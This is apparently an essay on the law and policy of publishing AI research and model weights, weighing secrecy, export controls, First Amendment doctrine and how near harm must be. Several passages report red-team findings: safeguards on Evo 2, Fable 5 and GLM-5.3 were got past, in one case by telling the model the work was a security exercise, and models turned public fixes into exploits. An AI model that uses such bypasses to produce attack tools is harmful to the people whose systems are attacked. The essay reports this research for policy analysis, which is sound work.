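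The study matches five levels of security to five levels of attacker, ranging from one person with some expertise, a few days and $1,000 to a state operation with a thousand specialists, years of work and up to $1 billion. The study lists 44 ways to steal an insight. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the lower levels this means ordinary good practice, such as need-to-know access, but at the top two a laboratory might need isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on where its researchers travel and whom they talk to.

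Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide a framework for keeping insights secret but deliberately take no position on which insights should be kept secret. Some of their observations would still help with that choice. A training recipe is of little use to a thief without large resources, but a small team can cheaply apply techniques for improving a finished model to weights that are already public. They also consider how long an insight will stay valuable before others find it, which for some insights is a few weeks.

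The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development, has proposed a rule in a draft treaty published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would restrict research on better or more efficient methods for creating frontier models, ways to train models on scattered or consumer hardware, approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and better AI chips. An international agency would class each activity as controlled or banned, and could reclassify activities as conditions changed. Governments would monitor controlled research and report on it. They would prohibit banned research and could not assist it by funding, teaching or publishing it.

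These rules would cover a paper on training a frontier model with half the computing power, even if its authors were careful and its readers harmless. The treaty's drafters would reply that the test should not be how close the danger is, because the treaty limits the computing power that anyone may use for AI, and each gain in efficiency makes those limits easier to evade. They think that by the time a particular paper created a clear and present danger, it would be too late to act. Chief Justice Vinson said much the same about the Communist Party in *Dennis*. The drafters' argument depends almost entirely on MIRI's estimate of the danger, and is sound if one accepts it. As in *Gitlow*, the drafters settle the question of danger once, for a whole class of publications. A US court would still apply the First Amendment, since a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

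### The case against secrecy

Other scientists discovered the weakness in Evo 2's safeguard because its weights were public and they could train the model further. If the developers had kept the weights private, they might have gone on believing that leaving out the viruses was enough, and a later developer might have relied on the same precaution. Security researchers argue that outsiders cannot test what is hidden from them. In AI, this argument is strongest when the hidden thing is a safeguard, and weaker when it is a list of toxic molecules, which nobody needs to inspect.

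Secrecy also makes people repeat work. The Brown students spent their $50,000 to obtain something that already existed. Secrecy harms safety too, because the same method often makes a model both more capable and easier to control. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer. They point out that a rival who had stolen the method before publication would have gained a lasting advantage. But researchers published it in 2017, and every developer could then use it to make models follow instructions. MIRI's treaty might well have restricted this research.

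Withholding research or a model gives power to whoever withholds it. When Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, it also chose whose software would get repaired first, and a small company outside the group could not appeal. If a few firms keep the best training methods to themselves for years, university scientists will be unable to check the firms' claims, and governments will have to ask the same firms what is dangerous. Publication would not fully solve this, since a university that cannot afford the computers can do little with a published training method.

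Laboratories often have mixed motives for withholding research. Some researchers accused OpenAI in 2019 of using fear to advertise GPT-2, though the company eventually released the whole model. Its secrecy about GPT-4 is harder to defend. OpenAI's technical report of March 2023 gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. A rule based on the intent behind publishing would never catch this, because the doubtful motive here is for withholding. A laboratory that wants its caution believed could state the harm it fears, set a date to review the decision, and publish if the harm has not appeared, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 but has rarely done since.

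## 2024 to 2026: Government control of AI releases and the free speech dispute

When a laboratory decides to release something, the US law most likely to restrict the release is export control, under which Daniel Bernstein needed a licence for his encryption program. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An export can also happen inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a visiting Canadian colleague, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to Canada.

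Those definitions alone would let officials require licences for a good deal of science, but two exclusions prevent this. The first covers published information and software, meaning anything its owner has made available to the public without limits on further distribution. Journal articles, talks at open conferences and files on public websites qualify, as do manuscripts submitted to journals for publication. Under this rule, Ron Fouchier would probably not have needed the licence that the Dutch government demanded for his flu paper.

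The second exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as long as they have not accepted secrecy for commercial or security reasons. A university group that posts all its work qualifies, but a company that keeps its training methods secret can use only the first exclusion, which applies as soon as it publishes them.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the publication exclusion to First Amendment values. But the exclusion is only a regulation, and the Commerce Department can narrow it, as it did in 2020 for computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. An ordinary AI paper is free of export control mainly because officials wrote the rules that way, though the Constitution would matter if they rewrote them.

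### The 2025 control on weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly limited exports of AI chips. It also put model weights on the control list for the first time. The weight controls applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted all published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that lawyers and policy analysts noticed this gap at once and found no good way to close it.

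The exemption seems backwards, because a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil but not to publish them for everyone in the world. It made little difference at the time because the best open models used less computing power than the threshold, but it would have mattered more with each new generation of open models.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding it, two days before most of the requirements were due to start. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the announcement as a policy of non-enforcement, while the Harvard Law Review treats the rule as repealed. Either way, in June 2026 the government was not enforcing any general export control on AI models.

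### The order of June 12

Anthropic launched the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse for computer intrusion. Mythos 5 was for government bodies and selected companies. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order under which developers could choose to work with the government before releasing their most capable models.

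At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the requirement was to last until BIS sent another letter revising or withdrawing it. Officials call this type of letter an "is informed" letter. It binds one company immediately, without public notice or comment, and BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

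Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, in the 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, in the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a foreign military-intelligence service will get or use an item. The second provision concerns a list of countries that includes China and Russia, but Lutnick's order also covered Canadians and Danes. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for a worldwide requirement on such grounds.

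Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He explained that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), but did not describe these further. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

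Lutnick restricted who could use the models, not the publication of research. Anthropic could still publish papers about both models, including reports of what they could do, and anyone else could discuss them. The restrictions did hinder research indirectly, because foreign scientists at Anthropic were barred from systems they had helped build and outside researchers could no longer test them. Although the episode is good evidence of how officials act on a claim that AI is dangerous, it gives little indication of how far a court would let them restrict a scientific paper.

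### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers working from Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in Washington, describing the harm to the company in its complaint as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). In the Pentagon Papers case, it was the government that had to prove immediate and irreparable harm.

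Legion argued, among other claims, that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). That claim depends on what counts as an export. Customers send questions to a model running on Anthropic's computers and receive its answers, but the model itself stays on those computers. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying code or technology, and it said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill, still pending at the end of June, would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

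The government's best reply relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If access lets a competitor copy much of what a model can do, access starts to look like a transfer. The Harvard Law Review disputes this because the regulations do not treat handing over compiled software as a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a narrower theory, under which a particular answer could be controlled technology if it contained information someone needs for a cyberattack. That theory might justify an order to block such answers, but it would not justify turning off the model for a Canadian drafting a contract unless the company's filters did not work.

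The Harvard Law Review also argues that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on the exclusion for published software. That seems optimistic, since the public could use Fable 5 but never had a copy of it.

Legion seems to have the better argument about the word "export", but winning would still be hard because the 2018 statute exempts export decisions from most of the court review that agency actions normally face. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The government can argue that withdrawing the order left nothing to decide, and Legion can answer that Lutnick could send a new letter at any time. Bernstein's case, the *Progressive* case and Fouchier's case all ended without a final decision on whether the government could demand permission. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software counts as speech, so the limits of the government's power to license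 it remain unsettled.

### Was the danger clear and present?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's fears. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made a cyber weapon operable. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Anthropic refused.

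Anthropic disputed how serious this was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could find without a bypass. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a general way past them. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. Anthropic had a commercial interest in its version, but the disagreement was about a technical fact, and a neutral expert with access to both models could probably have settled most of it within days.

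Reports differ on the reasons Lutnick himself gave. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reprinting Bloomberg, says he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, relays a Reuters report that Lutnick pointed to misuse by military-intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Both can be right, because he named the kind of misuse the regulation concerns without explaining what the models would let a foreign spy do.

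The order would have failed the 1919 test if judged on the letter alone. Congress may prevent foreign attacks on American computers, but nearly any capable software carries some risk that a hostile intelligence service will use it, and restricting software on that ground is close to applying the bad tendency test. Lutnick described no particular attack, so a judge could not have decided whether the danger was clear or how near it was.

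Sacks's version of events makes a much stronger case. If he was right, an attacker needed only an account and the bypass. That is fewer steps from the service to harm than from Schenck's leaflet to harm, so the proximity requirement would have been easy to meet. It is less certain that the danger was clear, because if rival models could find the same flaws, switching off Fable 5 would have protected nobody. Limiting the order to foreigners was also odd, since an American criminal could have used the bypass just as well. The order stopped Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from its foreign customers.

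No court would have decided the matter on Holmes's test, and it is doubtful that using a commercial service counts as speech. A brief halt while somebody checks a serious report is still reasonable policy. Judge Warren's worry about irreversible mistakes is a fair argument for such a halt, even if it was a poor one for banning a magazine article indefinitely. Lutnick's order, however, had no end date and did not provide for an outside check.

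### Burleson and Lutnick

Lutnick stopped two products with one letter. The closest parallel from the Red Scare is Albert Burleson's control of the mails, which let him ruin a magazine without going before a jury. In both cases, much of the damage fell on small parties with little influence, such as Legion, which had no part in the dispute over safeguards.

Wartime prosecutions also depended heavily on which federal district a speaker lived in, and in 2026 the government's treatment of AI developers differed by company. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Hegseth's department had already labelled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain after a separate dispute over a contract. In August 2026 a California judge found that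 the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism (Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different law (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*), and in October Anthropic asked that court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

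None of this proves the June order was a punishment. Sacks describes an ordinary security motive, which may have been the real one. But there was no published standard to compare the order with, so the suspicion was hard to rebut. Within a week, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask about this new use of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

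In other ways the government behaved far better than it had in 1918. Nobody went to prison, the order did not mention anyone's opinions, and Lutnick reversed it in less than three weeks, whereas Debs waited more than two years for his release. But Lutnick never said what would show that he had been right, just as wartime officials never had to say when the harm they feared would occur. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as having evaluated the risks "now presented" by the models, which could mean either that Anthropic had fixed a serious problem or that the problem had always been small.

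### Are weights speech?

Anthropic's weights stayed on its own computers throughout, so the June order did not test what happens when a developer wants to publish its weights. That question became more pressing in July 2026, when there was talk in Washington of banning Chinese AI models, many of which have open weights. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) argues against such a ban. If weights are not speech, Congress can license their release much as it licenses aircraft, and the clear-and-present-danger test and its successors do not apply.

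Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the First Amendment generally does not protect the distribution of model weights. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) responds to civil society groups and academics who had warned the Commerce Department that export controls on weights might be unconstitutional. These critics relied on Bernstein's case and the decisions that followed it. Rozenshtein replies that those courts protected source code because programmers read it and use it to explain ideas to one another. Weights, he argues, are lists of billions of numbers that nobody reads and whose main use is to make a computer do something.

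Rozenshtein argues that weights do not count as speech merely because they teach people about the model. He borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr, that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone the padlock. If that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech. Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. Users may have a right to run a model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its compiled code is unreadable. Someone might also release weights as a protest against regulation, though even then the government could restrict the release for an important reason unrelated to the message.

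Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein applied similar reasoning to a California bill, SB 1047, in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that they had reasonably ruled out certain catastrophic abilities or to take precautions against misuse. Few developers could have taken such precautions after publishing a model's weights. The three disagreed about whether the bill was wise but agreed that it was constitutional, because it regulated weights for what they do. They compared it to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

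Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, takes the opposite view of language models in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He would make the government show that any law aimed at the size, development or distribution of these models is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts call this test strict scrutiny, and most laws that face it fail. Salib and his co-authors would apply a much weaker test, roughly the one the Second Circuit applied to the program for copying DVDs.

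Paradis begins his argument with the training data. A developer selects an enormous collection of human writing and decides how much each part should count. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive, even when algorithms do much of the compiling. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would produce different descriptions of the world from one trained on MSNBC transcripts, so Paradis thinks the developer's choices express a point of view. He does not think it matters that people cannot read the model's weights, since they cannot read the pits on a compact disc either, and nobody doubts that the law protects the song recorded on it.

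Rozenshtein and Paradis disagree about which parts of an AI system are speech. Rozenshtein thinks training code is speech and weights are mostly functional. Paradis thinks the weights are speech and the algorithms are instructions, which courts allow governments to regulate fairly freely.

Paradis's argument is strong against a law that punishes a developer for its choice of training data. China audits models for political content, and an American version should fail under any theory, as Salib and his co-authors accept. The argument is much weaker against a law about dangerous abilities. A model differs from a compact disc, which plays back one particular song, because it can produce endless text that its developer never chose and might well reject. Even if a court treated weights as partly expressive, it would still have to decide what to do about their function. Judges upheld the ban on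 the DVD program even though they accepted that the program was speech.

The courts have not settled the question. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) discussed it again in April, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still described it as unclear at the end of October.

### Text that nobody wrote

A model's answers raise a slightly different problem, because anyone can read them. Salib and his co-authors argue that these answers are not the speech of the developer or the user. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of an insect that no engineer at OpenAI has heard of, and it can name a favourite member of the Beatles whom both its maker and its user dislike. On this view, a rule against answers that explain how to make a biological weapon does not silence anyone. The government would still have to respect people's rights to read the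 answers and to use the model as a tool for their own writing, but those rights get weaker protection.

Mark and Scher disagree in part. They think courts will probably protect text that a person uses a model to write, much as courts protect corporate spending that amplifies a political message. The Supreme Court has also protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though its authors had no First Amendment rights. Mark and Scher would treat even instructions for a biological weapon as speech, but argue that the government's interest is strong enough to restrict them.

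A paper that a researcher publishes under her own name is plainly her speech, even if it contains a pathogen design that she took from an AI model and checked. To restrict the paper, the government would have to justify restricting her speech.

### Classifying a paper and licensing a model

Congress could respond to dangerous AI by classifying some research or by requiring a licence to release a model. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat these two approaches very differently. Classifying research would lead to what they call a classic prior restraint. Classification alone does not stop a newspaper from publishing, so the government would eventually have to enforce it against a publisher and meet the Pentagon Papers standard of direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

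Mark and Scher doubt that the government could justify a prior restraint on AI research. In the *Progressive* case, everybody knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. They found no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI, and no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival. A paper on a cheaper training method would be an especially hard case for the government, because it would have to show certain and immediate harm from a result that has no effect until somebody spends a large sum on computers.

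Licensing a model is more promising. Mark and Scher call it an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if the procedure is fair. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to the state's censors, and was convicted even though the state admitted that it would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction and held that a censorship system needs three safeguards:

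- The censor has the burden of proving that the law does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film, and any delay before a judge rules may only preserve the existing situation.
- The court must decide promptly.

Mark and Scher add a requirement for clear standards for granting or refusing a licence, which the Court imposed in a case about parade permits in Birmingham, Alabama. They also note that a permit system needs fewer safeguards if it ignores the content of speech and regulates only its time, place and manner. A test of whether a model can break into computers might count as content-neutral, but a test of whether it will write about pathogens looks more like a rule about content.

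Lutnick's order would have failed all of these requirements. He published no standard, set no deadline for BIS and left Anthropic to apply for a licence and argue its case. These failures do not make the order unconstitutional, because the *Freedman* rules apply only to restrictions on speech, but the export system would need major changes before a court would accept it for publications.

Mark and Scher are rather too confident that licensing would survive a First Amendment challenge. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, comparing the publication of a dangerous model to material support for a terrorist group. But that decision did not restrict independent speech, and a developer who posts weights for everyone is not working with any group. The other cases they cite support their argument better. Courts have let the government prosecute the unlicensed export of nuclear reactor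 software and restrict computer files for making untraceable guns, usually without deciding whether the software was speech. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, lists the work under the title of Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) and cautions that it is a starting point outside the team's expertise.

They also expect legal trouble outside the First Amendment. When an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance, the Supreme Court requires that Congress clearly granted it. A licensing system for AI would therefore need a new statute, and relying on an old export law instead would be risky. Thorlin (2026), *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, expands the worry about needing a new statute into a general warning that the Court's recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open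 weights.

Vagle sensibly advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. If a court later decides that they are, the law will probably need those protections to have any chance of surviving. If they are not, developers still get a published standard, a deadline and review by a judge. Anthropic and Rozenshtein had both called for something similar in June, a statutory process with clear rules.

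Speed would be the hardest safeguard to keep. A censor can watch a film in two hours, whereas testing a model for dangerous abilities may take weeks, and the examiners may want longer if they find something. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, so the examiners cannot approve a release and correct a mistake afterwards. Congress would have to choose a deadline long enough for a real test and short enough that a judge would not regard the delay as a ban.

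## How near the harm must be: the test applied to AI findings

Anyone who sets a waiting period before a release has to decide how soon harm might follow. Holmes called this a matter of "proximity and degree" but never said what a judge should measure, and "near" can mean at least three different things.

A harm can be near in time, like an attack planned for tomorrow, or near in the chain of causes, when few people still have to act before it happens. People also call a publication an immediate danger because nobody can take it back, even if the harm is years away. Judge Warren had this in mind when he stopped the article on the hydrogen bomb, and it accounts for much of the worry about releasing model weights.

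A harm can be near in one of these senses and distant in another. If someone tells a hired killer where a witness will be living next year, the harm is distant in time, but only one person has to act. A false rumour that a bank is failing can ruin the bank in a day, but only through the choices of thousands of customers, and the bank can try to correct the rumour.

Most AI findings are many steps and a long time away from causing harm, so the imminence test would allow their publication. But publication can almost never be undone. A rule based on irreversibility alone would restrict far too much, because it would also cover harmless papers.

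### Tracing the steps

The table estimates how soon each kind of publication could lead to harm if a capable reader wanted to cause it. It lists software flaws and pathogen designs separately because, although both are hazardous products of a model, they could lead to harm on very different timescales. Only the times for software are based on much measurement.

| Publication | What others must still do | Shortest likely time | What could stop them |
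|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched software flaw | Write an attack, choose a target, get in | Hours or days | A repair, or other defences around the target |
| Model weights | Run the model, get past any refusals, carry out an attack | Days, for a software attack | Repairs made before the release |
| Pathogen design | Obtain DNA, build the organism, produce and release it | Months | DNA screening, failure in the laboratory, police, vaccines |
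| Report of what a model can do | Get access to the model, get past its safeguards, carry out an attack | Depends on the attack | The developer, if the model is closed |
| General training method | Pay for computers, train a model, then misuse it or pass it to someone who does | Many months | A different decision by any of these people |

A published flaw with no fix comes closest to what Holmes described. Attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the 2025 average at minus seven days, meaning attackers typically started a week before the software's maker released a fix.

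The negative figure is alarming, but it is poor evidence against publishing, because attackers who were already using a flaw in secret did not learn about it from a researcher's paper. The average also leaves out every flaw that nobody exploited. Rapid7, a company that sells security products, counts confirmed attacks on 146 serious flaws newly disclosed in 2025, or 0.8% of disclosures, in its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026). The median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to the US government's list of exploited flaws was five days. Attackers will probably never exploit any particular published flaw, but when they do exploit one, they tend to act quickly.

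AI models have since made it quicker to write attacks based on published security fixes. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview 18 fixes showing what Mozilla had changed in the part of its Firefox browser that runs programs in web pages. The model wrote its first working attack in just under an hour and eight in about twelve hours. The median wait between the publication of a fix and the release of a Firefox version containing it was 19 days.

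That experiment tested one component outside the browser. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, attacked the whole browser with GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model broke into all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, with a limit of 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing for each. Its fastest attack took 12 hours. But the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in all, and they failed to break into Google's Chrome after spending a similar sum on it.

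In both experiments, the dangerous publication was a security fix. Mozilla posted its fixes to protect people, but attackers could use them to find the flaws. If only the nearness of the harm mattered, security fixes would be among the first things a government could restrict. Ament and colleagues recommend a sensible and much smaller remedy, which is for developers to keep a fix private until they are ready to ship it.

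Weights are almost as close to harm when the model is good at breaking into software. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 for this reason and gave selected security partners early access. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Ament's team met no refusals after telling the model that the work was a security exercise.

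Although few steps remained, no disaster visibly followed in the first weeks. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays commentator Nathan Lambert's assessment that by October 6, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to the model. Later that month Lambert was less sure. His *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes a rush of critical flaw disclosures, nicknamed "Black October", as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Neither observation is strong evidence about this release, because criminals seldom announce which model they used, and defenders also use AI to find and disclose flaws.

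Readers of a report on what a model can do mainly learn where to look for help. If the model is closed, its developer can remove the danger by blocking the use the report describes, even if the report stays in circulation. Nobody can do that once a model's weights are published, so the same report is more dangerous when it concerns an open model.

A general training method is farthest from harm, because each step between publication and harm is a separate decision by someone the author has probably never met. The main exception is an inexpensive technique for improving a finished model.

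### What novices managed in a laboratory

Using a pathogen design requires laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with such work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters turned off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with no one to teach them the techniques.

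The tasks imitated parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was whether a participant completed three of them: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

AI did seem to help with the easier parts. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered them, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

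The trial does not prove that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues designed it on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It also tested models from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case.

AI made a much larger difference on work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. The models alone often did better than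 the novices using them, so people with more practice using AI could probably have gained more.

The two results are compatible because a model can supply a plan in minutes, but the novice still has to keep cells alive for weeks. The laboratory trial's combined total may be the most relevant figure for a published pathogen design. Nine of 153 people, with or without AI, finished the core tasks in eight weeks, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials. That suggests a beginner who downloads a design is a long way from causing an epidemic. It is little evidence of what a trained virologist could do, and a trained virologist is probably the reader to worry about.

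Both studies compared people who had a model with people who had the internet, so they are evidence about releasing models and only indirectly about releasing papers.

Hong and colleagues also had to decide whether to publish a report of what models can do in a hazardous field. An advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts considered the risks and authorised publication. The reassuring result made that decision fairly easy. If the AI group had done far better, would-be attackers would have learned from the paper that the models worked, but health officials would also have needed the paper much more.

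### How long a capability stays scarce

When a company keeps a powerful model private, other developers will eventually release something similar. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the fullest account of how long that takes. The institute tested models on 70 short computer security tasks and on longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step intrusion into a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

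GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the network, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Most of the open models that AISI tested in 2025 had been six to ten months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

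Estimates of the lag in general ability vary more. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public tests overstate the ability of open models. If so, a capability stays secret somewhat longer than one would infer from the headline numbers, but still less than a year.

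Cost matters too, because a capability that only a rich company can afford is less dangerous than one that a criminal can run at home. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of reaching a given test score may fall 10- to 1,000-fold each year, depending on the score, and a separate study that found yearly falls of about 3-fold and 24-fold on two mathematics tests. At the slowest of these rates, the $1,000 attack on Firefox would cost about $310 a year later, and at a tenfold rate, $100. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip catch up with the best models within a year.

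An AI laboratory can use these figures to estimate how long a secret about a model's abilities is likely to last. It cannot use them to tell whether one paper would shorten the lag, because they are averages over many models and don't include what each developer learned from whom. The figures are also nearly irrelevant to the later steps towards an epidemic, since cheaper computing does not make biological laboratory work easier.

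### Waiting until the danger is near

Some people argue that a rule requiring imminence will always apply too late to AI, because the harm builds up from many publications. Suppose a model capable of serious harm costs $100 million to train, and researchers then publish ten methods that each halve the cost. After the tenth, training the model costs about $98,000. The first method saved $50 million, but the model was still too expensive for nearly everyone. The tenth saved only about $98,000, but it may have made the model affordable for a criminal gang.

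A judge who reviewed ten papers separately would probably find the harm remote for the first nine and might block the tenth. By then the first nine would have revealed almost everything needed to cause the harm, and nobody could take that information back. Judge Warren's point about irreversible mistakes therefore applies to the early papers as well as the last one.

The argument is sound within its limits, but Holmes reasoned in much the same way about draft resistance in *Frohwerk* (1919), and Chief Justice Vinson did the same about revolution in *Dennis* (1951). People went to prison because of these fears, which nobody could test.

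The AI argument is stronger than Vinson's about how danger accumulates, because a training method that halves the cost will still halve it in ten years, while political arguments can lose their appeal. Anyone with enough computers can also measure the saving. But the AI argument is about as weak as Vinson's on whether the disaster will happen, because nobody can measure the chance that a stranger will use the cheaper model to kill people. The decision to restrict publication depends on that chance at least as much as on the saving.

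Under the cumulative argument, each paper adds only a little to the danger, so suppressing one would barely reduce it. The argument therefore supports controlling a whole field, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes, much better than it supports an order against one author.

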